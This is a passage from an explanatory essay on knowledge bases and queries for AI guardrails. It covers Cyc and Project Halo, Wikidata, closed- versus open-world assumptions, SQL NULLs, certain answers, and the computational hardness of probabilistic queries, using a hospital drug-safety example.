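This is only an argument, because the rules have exceptions and some parents cry instead. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and uses further rules to choose between them. Lenat and Marcus imagine a Spaniard called Fred who lives in Vitoria. Most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc chooses the more specific argument and concludes that Fred speaks Basque at home. In the real Vitoria, most people speak Spanish at home, so a system with this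 rule would give a wrong answer and explain it clearly. The method also gives no probability, so the officer would learn which argument Cyc chose, but not whether the chance of a serious reaction was 36% or 90%.

The bigger problem was speed. One step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could produce tens of billions of conclusions, and a general theorem prover has to search among them. Cycorp kept CycL as the language for stating knowledge, but also stored that knowledge in other forms for faster, specialised modules.

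One module handles relations that form chains, such as physical location. To check whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover might have to go through the county, the state, the country and so on. For a chain of eight places, the module stores all 28 pairs in advance instead of the seven links, so it can answer in one step. Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow on a new task, the staff asked human experts how they avoided long chains of reasoning, and often built a module from their answer. Cyc had 20 of these modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

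Cyc kept its general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat's team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They turned it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

An expressive language therefore worked for writing knowledge down, but Cyc could reason with that knowledge only by translating it into many narrower forms. Lenat and Marcus call it a trap to believe that one representation would be enough. The answer to a query in such a language may follow from the axioms without any module being able to find it, so there may be a serious reaction even if Cyc finds none.

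### Project Halo

Outsiders have rarely been able to test Cyc, but there was one good public comparison. In 2002, Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, began the pilot phase of Project Halo, whose long-term aim was a computer tutor for the sciences. Three teams, from the research institute SRI International, the German company Ontoprise and Cycorp, had four months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry textbook. Their systems then answered 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit. Three chemistry professors marked both the answers and the explanations.

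The teams spent two weeks translating the English questions into formal queries by hand, so the systems did not have to understand English. A committee checked that nobody fluent in both languages could infer more from the formal version than from the original. The scores therefore show how well the systems did with carefully checked formal queries.

| Part of the exam | Correctness |
|---|---|
| 50 multiple-choice questions | SRI and Ontoprise about 70%, Cycorp just over 50% |
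| 25 detailed-answer questions, mostly calculations | Cycorp slightly ahead |
| 25 free-form questions, mostly explanations | SRI well ahead |
| Whole exam | Above 40% for all three systems, according to most of the markers |

The overall result was comparable to a grade of 3 out of 5, close to the human average of 2.82 and better than Vulcan had expected. SRI came first overall, slightly ahead of Ontoprise, with Cycorp third.

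Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as the others, but the team could not show any measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. Ontoprise started from scratch and used only 41 concepts and 345 axioms. Its system finished the exam in about two hours, while Cycorp's took more than twelve, partly because of a crash. When Cycorp's system could not prove any of the multiple-choice options, it tried to rule out the wrong ones and got no credit if several were left, so some of its lost marks had little to do with chemistry.

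This is evidence against the idea that a large store of common sense helps with every task, but Halo did little to test common sense. Vulcan chose these 70 pages partly because they were self-contained and didn't require reasoning about uncertainty or diagrams.

Many failures occurred because engineers encoded incorrect knowledge, overlooked an assumption or stated a rule at the wrong level of generality. SRI had four chemists on its team, which seems to have helped a lot, and the other teams said afterwards that they would do the same. Explanations were another weakness. Some of Cycorp's ran to more than 16 pages and buried the chemistry under routine arithmetic.

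All three systems also failed on several questions about the methods of chemistry. One asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid, and whether the result was acceptable. The usual formula for the concentration of hydrogen ions gives

[H⁺] ≈ √(Kₐ × c) = √(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸

Here Kₐ measures the strength of the acid and c is its concentration. The result corresponds to a pH of about 7.4, but adding an acid to pure water cannot raise its pH above 7. The formula ignores the hydrogen ions from the water itself. Including them gives a pH just below 7. To answer the question, a system needs to represent when the formula applies as well as the formula itself.

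Each team spent roughly $700,000 to encode 70 pages, or $10,000 per page. At that rate, encoding the first 650 pages of the same textbook would cost $6.5 million. Vulcan concluded that the cost had to fall a long way before anyone could build the tutor it wanted. Language models can now answer similar questions without this manual encoding.

Halo did not settle how much the wording of a formal query affects the answer. Only Ontoprise tested different encodings of the same question, and it did so for just two questions. The answers were similar, though the explanations changed slightly.

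### Was the knowledge worth entering?

Lenat maintained until his death in 2023 that reliable AI needs explicit knowledge and that Cyc had solved most of the problems of representing it. He and Marcus argued that language models produce plausible text but can't show what it is based on, whereas Cyc can trace each conclusion to its sources.

Some of Cyc's applications support this. Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic built a system that let medical researchers query records of heart patients. Lenat later said that 95% of the assertions the system used to answer their queries were already in Cyc. In another project, Cyc looked for causal chains behind statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and about ten further steps to early osteoporosis. The chain also implied that such a patient should have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers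 could check in the patient database.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a case of possible insider dealing. Cyc found from an organisational chart that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and it had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The rule is a good example of what Lenat had in mind, because a bank's database would be unlikely to include it.

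Critics objected almost from the start. Drew McDermott, who had once favoured the use of logic in AI, attacked the general method in *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987). Researchers were writing down people's knowledge as axioms before working out how a program would use it. McDermott argued that this makes sense only if a large part of thinking is deduction, which he had come to doubt. Cyc's developers replaced its theorem prover with other modules, which gives him some support, although many of those modules still perform deductions.

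In 2015, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the lack of any published, systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc's reception outside Cycorp lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system is closed. After Lenat's death, according to PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, Marcus said that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but had shown at least part of the way.

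Liu goes further and concludes that the project failed, because Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came. This seems right with respect to Lenat's original goal. Cyc was supposed to start learning by reading in the mid-1990s, but in 2023 people were still checking each axiom by hand.

It is harder to say whether Cyc was a useful vocabulary for formal queries. The 95% figure shows that the Cleveland system reused a lot of existing knowledge, but it doesn't show that a smaller ontology written just for heart patients would have done worse. Halo made roughly that comparison for chemistry, and the smaller ontologies did better.

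### Breadth without axioms: Freebase and Wikidata

Unlike Cyc, Freebase (2007–2016) and Wikidata (2012–present) contain few general rules. Instead, volunteers and automated programs have contributed simple facts about as many things as possible. Wikidata stores the fact that the capital of France is Paris as `Q142 P36 Q90`, where the codes stand for France, "capital" and Paris. It has more than 100 million items, although many have few facts attached, while Cyc had about 1.5 million terms in 2017.

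This makes Wikidata a much better vocabulary for questions about particular people, places and films. But it has no rules about parents and first steps, so no query can derive that the person watching is smiling. Editors can attach constraints to a property, such as that a person should have only one date of birth, but a violation usually just produces a warning, so two conflicting dates can both remain, each with its own source. For a single disputed fact, this serves part of the purpose of a microtheory.

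Giving up axioms also moves some of the reasoning into the query. Wikidata has one property for "instance of" (P31) and another for "subclass of" (P279). To find every seizure, including the tonic-clonic ones, a query needs the path `P31/P279*`, which means one "instance of" link followed by any number of "subclass of" links. In Cyc, one general rule about `isa` and `genls` covers this for every query. With Wikidata, a semantic parser has to include the full path each time. If it leaves out `/P279*`, the query still runs normally but misses the tonic-clonic seizures.

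### Axioms written by language models

If axioms are useful but take too much work to write by hand, a language model might write them. Lenat and Marcus describe an early attempt in which GPT-3 translated a question into CycL. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked right at first glance, but in it the date touched the object, several predicate names were wrong, and "you" was missing.

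They still thought that such drafts could be useful if Cyc repaired them. They also proposed training a better translator from Cyc's own assertions, which Cyc can already turn into passable English. A language model would translate that English back into CycL, and Cycorp could correct the model by comparing its output with the original assertion. This would provide millions of training examples without any new annotation, though all of them would be in Cyc's stilted English.

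GPT-3 is a very old model by now, and today's models write formal languages far better. Writing a well-formed axiom is easier than choosing a true one, however. *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (2025) introduces a benchmark, OntoAxiom, for testing whether models can identify five common types of axiom. In the hospital's case, they might look like this:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Subclass | Every seizure is a reaction |
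| Subproperty | Whatever killed a patient also harmed the patient |
| Disjointness | Nothing is both a vehicle and a drug |
| Domain | Whoever "took" something is a patient |
| Range | Whatever someone "took" is a drug |

According to *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse* (2026), recent research found that language models do significantly better on subclass axioms than on domain, range and disjointness axioms. This is a serious weakness because domain and range axioms produce new conclusions, and disjointness axioms help catch the false ones. For example, if a clerk records that Dev took a taxi, the range axiom in the table implies that the taxi is a drug. The system can detect a contradiction if the ontology also contains an axiom that nothing is both a vehicle and a drug, but if the model omitted that axiom, the taxi stays in the list of drugs.

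A model may also name the same concept inconsistently, writing "side effect" in one axiom and "adverse reaction" in another, so a query that uses one name misses facts stored under the other. The competition paper describes a remedy for the related task of assigning terms to types. The system represents each term as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then chooses a type from among the term's nearest neighbours. This was more accurate than letting the model write the type freely.

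Few figures exist for the error rate of machine-written axioms at anything like Cyc's scale. In 2006, Cycorp tested a system that translated English sentences into CycL and used Cyc to check the results. Human reviewers judged about half of its output correct. A current language model would surely do better, but people would still need to find the remaining errors, since one false axiom can affect every query that uses its predicate. Even at one minute each, checking 30 million assertions would take about 250 person-years.

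A hospital doesn't need 30 million assertions, and it may not need many axioms either. At GlaxoSmithKline, experts defined the company's vocabulary in a plain English document for a language model to read, and this was enough to fix most of GPT-4's faulty queries. Writing such a document takes far less work than encoding the same knowledge in CycL, but no program can check the definitions for contradictions or prove that a query follows them.

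## What an absent record means

Even with a good vocabulary, a query can find only what somebody recorded. If nobody entered Ben's seizure, the officer's query returns "false", which could mean that no patient on drug A had a serious reaction, or only that none is on file. Most query languages have a fixed rule for such cases, usually to treat a missing fact as false.

### "No" or "unknown"

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two rules. Under the closed-world assumption, a simple fact is false if there is no proof of it from the database. Under the open-world assumption, a fact with neither a proof nor a disproof is unknown. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, use a small example database about Marie Curie. It lists her Polish citizenship but not her French one:

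| Was Marie Curie a citizen of … | Closed world | Open world | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France? | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Australia? | No | Unknown | No |

The closed-world rule gives a wrong answer about France. The open-world rule avoids wrong answers, but it returns "unknown" for both a real citizenship and an absurd one.

The closed-world assumption works well when an organisation controls the facts it records. *Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, 2016) gives the example of an airline, where a flight missing from the database never took place. A hospital doesn't control when its patients have seizures, so a missing row in its database is much weaker evidence that no seizure occurred.

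Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, described a way for a program to draw negative conclusions. It may conclude "not P" once every possible proof of P has failed. Here is a program with two rules, in the Datalog notation in which `:-` means "if":

```
harm    :- took(x), had(x, y), serious(y).
cleared :- not harm.
```

The first rule is the officer's question, and the second clears drug A if the program cannot prove harm. Without a record of Ben's seizure, the program checks Ana, whose rash is not on the list of serious reactions, and then Ben and Carla, who have no reactions on file. It cannot prove harm from any of them, so it concludes "not harm" and therefore "cleared". If a clerk now adds `had(ben, seizure)`, the program can prove harm, and "cleared" no longer follows.

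In ordinary logic, adding a fact never undoes a conclusion. The textbook chapter *Complete Knowledge Assumption* calls reasoning non-monotonic when a new fact can undo a conclusion. Such reasoning is useful for default rules, but it means that the next record could overturn drug A's clearance.

Clark also showed that the program's negative conclusions follow in ordinary logic from a "completed" database, in which each "if" becomes "if and only if". The hospital's completed database includes the claim that Ana's rash and Dev's seizure are the only reactions any patient ever had. A program that clears drug A relies on this claim, though nobody at the hospital would vouch for it.

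OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web, uses the open-world assumption instead. Given the same facts, an OWL reasoner cannot conclude whether drug A caused harm. If an axiom requires every reaction to have a date and Dev's seizure has none, the reasoner infers that an unrecorded date exists, whereas many databases would reject the row. To get a "no", someone has to add statements that imply it, for example that the patients on drug A had no reactions except rashes and that no rash is serious. Without such statements, the officer gets "unknown" for every drug that has no serious reactions on file, including drugs that thousands of patients have taken under close observation.

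### How one blank can empty a list

A row can also exist but have a blank in it. SQL marks the blank with NULL. Suppose Ben's seizure is back on file, and a nurse reports another rash but forgets to enter the patient's name. The Had table now contains Ana, Ben, Dev and NULL. The officer wants to know which patients took drug A and had no reaction:

```sql
SELECT patient FROM Took
WHERE patient NOT IN (SELECT patient FROM Had);
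```

Before the nurse's report, this query returned Carla. Now it returns nothing. Carla stays on the list only if she differs from every name in Had:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Carla ≠ Ana | true |
| Carla ≠ Ben | true |
| Carla ≠ Dev | true |
| Carla ≠ NULL | unknown |
| All four together | unknown |

SQL has three truth values, and any ordinary comparison with NULL yields the third, "unknown". An AND condition is false if any part is false; otherwise, a single unknown part makes it unknown. WHERE keeps only rows for which the condition is true, so it excludes Carla. *Database Research needs an Abstract Relational Query Language* (2025) points out that a single NULL in the inner list always empties the result, however many patients there are.

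The officer could also write the query like this:

```sql
SELECT patient FROM Took
WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT * FROM Had WHERE Had.patient = Took.patient);
```

This version returns Carla, because the inner query finds no row where the names definitely match. Aref, Libkin and Martens (2026), in *Time to Move on*, expect most people to think the two forms are equivalent, and they are when there are no NULLs. A semantic parser could therefore learn either form from test databases without NULLs.

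Both results can mislead the officer. The empty list suggests that every patient on drug A had a reaction. The other list shows Carla as having had no reaction, although the rash may have been hers.

A NULL doesn't show why a value is missing. Aref and colleagues cite a survey of database practitioners that identified 23 cases in which people use it. It can mean that a value exists but nobody knows it, that the column doesn't apply, or that someone decided not to record the value. A blank date of death could mean that the patient is alive, or that the patient died and nobody recorded the date.

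Aref and colleagues want to remove NULL from query languages. Each column would get its own table, and a patient without a known date of death would have no row in the date-of-death table. They also report that ordinary two-valued logic gives the same results as SQL's three-valued logic on all but one of the queries in two standard benchmarks. Their proposal would probably prevent many programming errors, but the officer would still have to know whether an absent row means "alive" or "unknown".

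### Certain answers

Database theorists have a precise standard for queries on incomplete data. A completion of a database D is any full database that D could stand for, with a real value in place of each blank. The certain answers to a query Q are those that Q returns on every completion:

cert(Q, D) = ∩ Q(D′), over all completions D′ of D

If the nurse's patient was one of the hospital's four, there are four completions. The query for patients without a reaction returns Carla in three of them and nobody in the fourth, where the rash is hers. No patient is returned in all four, so there are no certain answers. By this standard, the NOT IN version is correct and the NOT EXISTS version is wrong.

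SQL can also miss a certain answer. Suppose Carla has a row in Had with a blank reaction, and the officer looks for patients whose reaction was a seizure or was not a seizure. Carla qualifies whatever the blank stands for, but SQL evaluates both halves of the condition as unknown and leaves her out. Guagliardo and Libkin write in *Correctness of SQL Queries on Databases with Nulls* that SQL's answers may be "just plain wrong" when there are blanks, and that SQL disregards certain answers because computing them takes so much work.

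The obvious way to find certain answers, meaning those that hold however the blanks are filled in, is to run the query on every completion. With 20 missing names and four possible patients for each, there are 4²⁰ completions, or about 1.1 trillion. Console, Guagliardo and Libkin (2017), in *On Querying Incomplete Information in Databases under Bag Semantics*, note that certain answers are easy to find for positive queries, which contain no negation, if the tables have no duplicate rows. The system can treat each blank as a new, made-up value, run the query as usual and discard any answers that contain a made-up value.

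The officer can use this shortcut for her original question, which is a positive query, but not for her search for patients *without* a reaction, which uses negation. According to *Querying Incomplete Data* (2023), negation makes the problem intractable, except in some mild forms. Guagliardo and Libkin examine approximations that return only certain answers but may miss some of them. That is sensible for a list of patients who had no reaction, because leaving Carla off is less dangerous than wrongly including her.

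All this assumes that the only gaps are blanks in existing rows. If whole rows may be missing too, any patient could have had a reaction that nobody reported, so the list of patients who certainly had none is always empty.

### From zero to an interval

Probabilistic databases have the same problem in another form, because a missing row normally has a probability of zero. Ceylan and colleagues point out that this makes little sense for knowledge bases that programs compile from web pages, because the programs find huge numbers of uncertain facts and keep only the most probable. In NELL, one such knowledge base, 99% of the facts have a probability above 0.91. Storing every fact isn't feasible, since a table of the probability that each pair among 7 billion people are siblings would take up 196 exabytes.

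Ceylan and colleagues instead let each unlisted fact have any probability between 0 and a limit, λ (lambda). A natural choice for λ is the threshold below which the program discards facts. The answer to a query is then an interval from the lowest possible probability to the highest. For a positive query, setting every unlisted fact to 0 gives the lower end, and setting every one to λ gives the upper end.

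Suppose 1,000 patients took drug A and none of them has a serious reaction on file. Each may have had one that nobody recorded, with a probability of at most 0.001. Any one of these 1,000 unlisted facts would make the answer "yes". The lower end of the interval is 0, and the upper end is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A closed-world system would have reported 0. The interval from 0 to 0.63 reflects the uncertainty better, but it is very wide and depends heavily on λ. With a λ of 0.0001 the upper end falls to about 0.10, and with 0.01 it is above 0.9999. The upper end also depends on the facts being independent. If at most one patient could have had an unrecorded reaction, the 1,000 probabilities would add up, and the upper end would be 1.

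Intervals do help to compare queries that would otherwise all get a probability of zero. NELL gave zero to both the true statement that the actor Robert Pattinson worked for the director Catherine Hardwicke and the weaker statement that he worked for some director. With a λ of 0.3, the upper ends of their intervals are 0.51 and 0.82, so the weaker statement correctly ranks as more probable.

The upper end is often so close to 1 that it is useless. Friedman and Van den Broeck therefore limit the average probability in each table. In one of their examples, a database of 500 people has no one on file as both a scientist and a resident of Springfield, and the question is whether there is such a person. Without this limit, the upper end differs from 1 only in the 191st decimal place. Limiting the average probability to 5% for being a scientist and 0.5% for living in Springfield lowers the upper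 end to 0.96.

This is still very high. If where people live had nothing to do with their professions, the same averages would give a probability of about 12%. The upper end has to allow for the worst case, where the people most likely to live in Springfield are also most likely to be scientists.

These models also assume a fixed list of people, so they leave out a patient the hospital never registered. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) allows for infinitely many unlisted facts by giving them probabilities that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The answer is again a single number, but someone has to choose how fast the probabilities shrink.

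### Declaring part of the data complete

Most databases are more complete for some kinds of facts than for others. A hospital may record every seizure on its wards but hardly any that patients have at home. It can express this with a completeness statement, which declares that the database contains all the true facts of a certain kind, such as seizures on the wards. For facts of that kind, an absent record means "no", and for all others it means "unknown".

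If 900 of the 1,000 patients spent the whole period on a ward, only 100 unlisted facts remain open. The upper end of the officer's interval then falls from 0.63 to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.10. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) proves a similar result for SQL. If completeness statements cover everything a query like the officer's depends on, ordinary SQL evaluation is safe even when the tables contain blanks.

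Someone has to know which parts of the source are complete, and that is hard to find out for a large public one. Wikidata can't have a meaningful overall completeness percentage, because many relations have no definite list to compare it with. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies, which included the violin and perhaps walking or eating chocolate. They no longer print examples of real gaps, because readers kept filling them in.

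For well-defined classes, researchers can estimate how much is missing from the way volunteers edit. If D is the number of items on file, n the number that editors touched in some period and f₁ the number that they touched exactly once, the estimated true total is

N = D / (1 − f₁/n)

If Wikidata's editors rarely come across the same painting twice, there are probably many more that nobody has entered. Suppose Wikidata lists 900 paintings by some artist, and in one month editors touch 300 of them, 60 only once. Those 60 are 20% of the 300, so the list is estimated to be 80% complete. The estimated total is then 900 / 0.8 = 1,125, which means about 225 paintings are missing. In tests on Wikidata, estimates of this kind converged to the true number for five of eight classes.

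Programs can also predict whether a particular list is complete. The simplest rule is to assume that if one of a person's awards is recorded, all of them are. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method that combines this rule with other clues, such as whether the person is famous and whether the list has stopped growing. On Wikidata and a similar knowledge base called YAGO, the method was highly accurate for nine of the ten relations tested. The exception was marriage, because it is hard to tell whether someone had another spouse.

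The simple rule would be dangerous in a hospital. Ana has a rash on file, so the rule implies that she never had a seizure. A hospital should instead rely on completeness statements from staff who know how each ward keeps its records, and review those statements regularly. If a ward stops reporting seizures during a staff shortage, a system using an old statement will give a definite "no" for every patient whose seizure went unreported.

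### Why a harm query errs towards "safe"

New rows can change the answer to the officer's question from "false" to "true", but never from "true" to "false". Under closed-world rules, every missing row therefore makes drug A look safer or leaves the answer unchanged. This bias doesn't average out over many queries. It is also worst for the drugs that most need checking, because a drug that three patients have taken will usually have a cleaner record than one that 3,000 have taken. (A drug that nobody has taken has a perfect record, though a question about its side effects presupposes that somebody took it.)

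The officer can reverse most of the bias by asking for evidence of safety instead of evidence of harm:

∀x (Took(x) → ∃v (FollowUp(x,v) ∧ Clear(v)))

This formula is true if every patient who took drug A had a follow-up visit at which a doctor found no serious reaction. A missing visit now makes the answer "false", so the drug isn't declared safe. A missing row in Took can still make the drug look safe, because it removes a patient from the check. The hospital therefore has to keep a complete list of who took the drug, which is much easier than recording everything that happened to them afterwards.

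A learned world model can instead estimate how likely harm is when there is no record of it. Suppose 2% of patients on drug A have a seizure, and the hospital records 80% of seizures and never records a false one. Carla took the drug and has no seizure on file. The probability that she had one anyway is

(0.02 × 0.2) / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98) ≈ 0.004

If the hospital has no record of a seizure, the probability that the patient had one is 0.4%. A closed-world system would give zero, and an open-world system would return "unknown". If the hospital recorded only 20% of seizures, the probability would be 1.6%. An absent record is therefore evidence that nothing happened, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably people keep records.

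The Scientist AI is supposed to reason this way. Its variables cover facts that nobody recorded, and Bengio and colleagues add selection variables, which represent whether a statement ends up in the data. In principle, the Predictor can therefore learn that nurses note seizures more reliably than headaches.

A probabilistic model could also learn from the absence of recorded seizures. At the rates above, 1,000 patients should produce about 16 recorded seizures, and the chance of none is about one in ten million. If none is on file, either the drug causes far fewer seizures than assumed or the staff aren't recording them. A good model would divide the probability between these explanations, while the closed-world query would still return "false".

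This approach is the best of the three for a decision that needs a number, if the model has learned realistic recording rates. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would approve drug A under closed-world rules. If it used the upper end of the interval, it would reject drug A, and with enough patients it would reject almost any drug.

But a world model can be wrong about what is missing, and Bengio and colleagues say their theorems do not settle whether the training data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. Their design can withhold a prediction when uncertainty is high, but this helps only if the Predictor's uncertainty reflects the missing information. A harmless drug and a ward that never reports seizures leave the same empty table, so the hospital would have to look outside its records to tell them apart, for example by phoning a random sample of the patients.

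## What it costs to compute the answer

Even if the hospital has a row for every relevant fact and an accurate probability for each row, the system still has to combine thousands of probabilities into one answer. This takes a fraction of a second for some queries, but for others, including the officer's, nobody knows an exact method that stays fast as the records grow.

Theorists usually study this cost in a tuple-independent probabilistic database, where the rows ("tuples") are independent of one another, as in the officer's first database. Each extra uncertain row doubles the number of possible worlds, so going through them all soon becomes impractical. Seven rows gave 128 worlds, and 40 rows give about 1.1 trillion.

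### Links that share facts

A faster method would work with the rows directly, but it is easy to get wrong. Suppose the hospital knows for certain that Ana had a rash and that Ben had a rash and a faint. It doesn't know whether Ana or Ben took drug A, or whether rashes and faints count as serious. Each of these four facts has a probability of 0.5. The officer's query is true if at least one of three links holds:

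- Ana took the drug, and rashes are serious.
- Ben took the drug, and rashes are serious.
- Ben took the drug, and faints are serious.

Each link has a probability of 0.25. If the links were independent, the probability that at least one holds would be 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.578. But the first two both depend on whether rashes are serious, and the last two both depend on whether Ben took the drug. To get the right answer, we can go through the possibilities for "serious", which are equally likely:

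| Serious reactions | The query is true if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rash and faint | Ana or Ben took the drug | 0.75 |
| Rash only | Ana or Ben took the drug | 0.75 |
| Faint only | Ben took the drug | 0.5 |
| Neither | (never) | 0 |

The average is 0.5.

The error is small here, but it can be very large. Suppose 1,000 patients had a rash, each took drug A with a probability of 0.5, and the probability that rashes are serious is 0.01. Someone almost certainly took the drug, so the right answer is about 0.01. Treating the 1,000 links as independent gives 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.99.

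### Easy queries and hard ones

The officer's query is a conjunctive query, which means that it joins predicates with "and" and puts ∃ in front of its variables. In *The Dichotomy of Conjunctive Queries on Probabilistic Structures*, Nilesh Dalvi and Dan Suciu proved that these queries fall into two groups with nothing in between. They later extended the result to unions of conjunctive queries, which join several of them with "or". Every such query is either safe or unsafe:

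- For a safe query, a program can compute the probability in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rows.
- An unsafe query is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

A program can tell whether a query is safe without looking at the data. For conjunctive queries that use each table only once, the test is short enough to do by hand. Such a query is hierarchical if, for any two variables, the lists of predicates that contain them have nothing in common or one list includes the other. Hierarchical queries of this kind are safe, and the rest are unsafe.

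In the officer's query, the list for x is Took and Had, and the list for y is Had and Serious. Both lists include Had, but neither contains the other, so the query is unsafe. The word "serious" makes her question hard. If she asked only whether any patient who took drug A had *any* reaction, the list for y would shrink to Had, which the list for x contains, and the query would be safe.

In the small example, all 16 worlds are equally likely, so computing the answer amounts to counting the worlds in which no link holds, of which there are 8. In each of these worlds, for every link, the patient didn't take the drug or the reaction isn't serious, or both. Counting the ways to satisfy a long list of such conditions is #P-hard. J. Scott Provan and Michael Ball proved this even for the case where each condition pairs an item from one group with an item from another, as the conditions here pair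 patients with reactions.

Unsafe queries stay hard even if the hospital rounds every doubtful probability to 0.5. The original proof for unions didn't settle this because it relied on many different probabilities. Kenig and Suciu (2020), in *A Dichotomy for the Generalized Model Counting Problem*, proved that every unsafe query is still #P-hard when the only probabilities are 0, 0.5 and 1, and that the same is true if any other fixed value between 0 and 1 replaces 0.5.

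### How firm the hardness is

Nobody has proved that #P-hard problems lack a fast algorithm. A program that counted solutions quickly would also reveal whether there are any, so it would prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether P = NP was still an open question in early December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proofs show that the permanent, a #P-complete function of a matrix, needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications, but they leave open whether other kinds of program could compute #P functions in polynomial time.

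Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96% confident that P ≠ NP. He also mentions that two companies recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how slow any solution to a standard logic problem must be. So there is probably no method that is fast for every unsafe query, but it would be rash to say exactly how slow the best one must be.

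### Making the officer's query easy

The officer can often avoid the problem by settling one of the three tables. Suppose pharmacy records show exactly who took drug A. Took then contains no uncertainty, so the test can ignore it. The list for x is now just Had, which the list for y contains, and the query is safe. The system can compute the answer in four steps:

1. Delete the rows of Had for patients who did not take the drug.
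2. For each reaction, work out the probability that at least one remaining patient had it. This is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each patient did not.
3. Multiply by the probability that the reaction is serious.
4. Combine the reactions in the same way as the patients in step 2.

If h(x,y) is the probability that patient x had reaction y, and s(y) the probability that y is serious, then

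P = 1 − Π [1 − s(y) × (1 − Π (1 − h(x,y)))]

where the outer product is over the reactions and the inner one over the patients who took the drug.

Suppose Ana and Ben both took drug A, and each of their three rows in Had now has a probability of 0.8. The probability that someone had a rash is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.48. The same calculation for the faint gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The answer is 1 − 0.52 × 0.6 = 0.688. These multiplications are correct because no uncertain fact affects more than one reaction. A program needs only one pass through Had, so it can handle a million rows easily.

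Settling the definition of Serious works just as well. If the officer and her colleagues agree on a definition that puts every reaction definitely on or off the list, the patients no longer share any uncertain facts, and the query is easy to compute even if nobody is sure who took the drug. If a few reactions remain doubtful, the system can repeat the easy computation for every combination of on and off, as in the table for Ana and Ben. Five doubtful reactions take 32 runs, which is fine, but 20 take about a million.

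She could also ask for each patient's probability of having taken drug A and had a serious reaction. This is always easy to compute, because fixing the patient leaves y as the only variable. In the original example, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for Ana and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for Ben. Combining these probabilities is the hard part, because both depend on whether rashes are serious.

Even then, the separate answers put bounds on the combined probability. It must be at least 0.375, because "any patient" includes Ben. It can be at most 1 − 0.75 × 0.625, or about 0.53, because shared facts of this kind make the two cases more likely to occur together. This interval comes only from skipping some of the computation, unlike the intervals for unlisted facts. If the hospital refuses any drug whose probability of harm is above 0.1, it can refuse this one without computing the exact probability.

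### Connected facts and extra axioms

Rows in a real hospital's database are often connected, as with the bad batch of drug A. A Bayesian network represents such connections by giving each variable a probability that depends on a few others, so a seizure might depend on the drug and the batch. Independent rows are a special case, so exact inference in these networks is #P-hard too. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check), and Dan Roth proved the stronger #P-hardness result in 1996.

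Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always help. Suppose a puzzle consists of conditions on yes/no variables, and each variable is set by a fair coin flip. The probability that all the conditions hold is zero if the puzzle has no solution and above zero if it has one. A method that was always right to within a factor of two could therefore determine whether any such puzzle has a solution.

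An absolute error is easier to limit, at least when there is no evidence. The system can draw 10,000 worlds at random and count how often the query is true, which gives a standard error of at most half a percentage point. This works poorly when the evidence is improbable, because rejection sampling then discards nearly every world. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, for queries with evidence, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 already guarantees an error of no more than 0.5, so no efficient method can guarantee a much smaller error in the worst case unless P = NP.

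Ontologies can add to the cost without making the query look any harder. Suppose the hospital's ontology has a predicate Harmed and this axiom:

∀x∀y (Took(x) ∧ Had(x,y) ∧ Serious(y) → Harmed(x))

The query ∃x Harmed(x) has one variable and one predicate, so it passes the hierarchical test. But a patient may now count as harmed either because a row records the harm or because the axiom implies it. The system therefore has to evaluate "a row records the harm, or the officer's old query is true", which is unsafe. A user who sees only the short query can't tell that it is hard to evaluate. The safety test has to examine the query after the system has applied the axioms. Richer ontology languages also make the logical reasoning slower.

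### Sampling, circuits and structure

These hardness results all describe the worst case, but a hospital has one particular database and may accept an answer that is off by 1%. Several methods take advantage of this.

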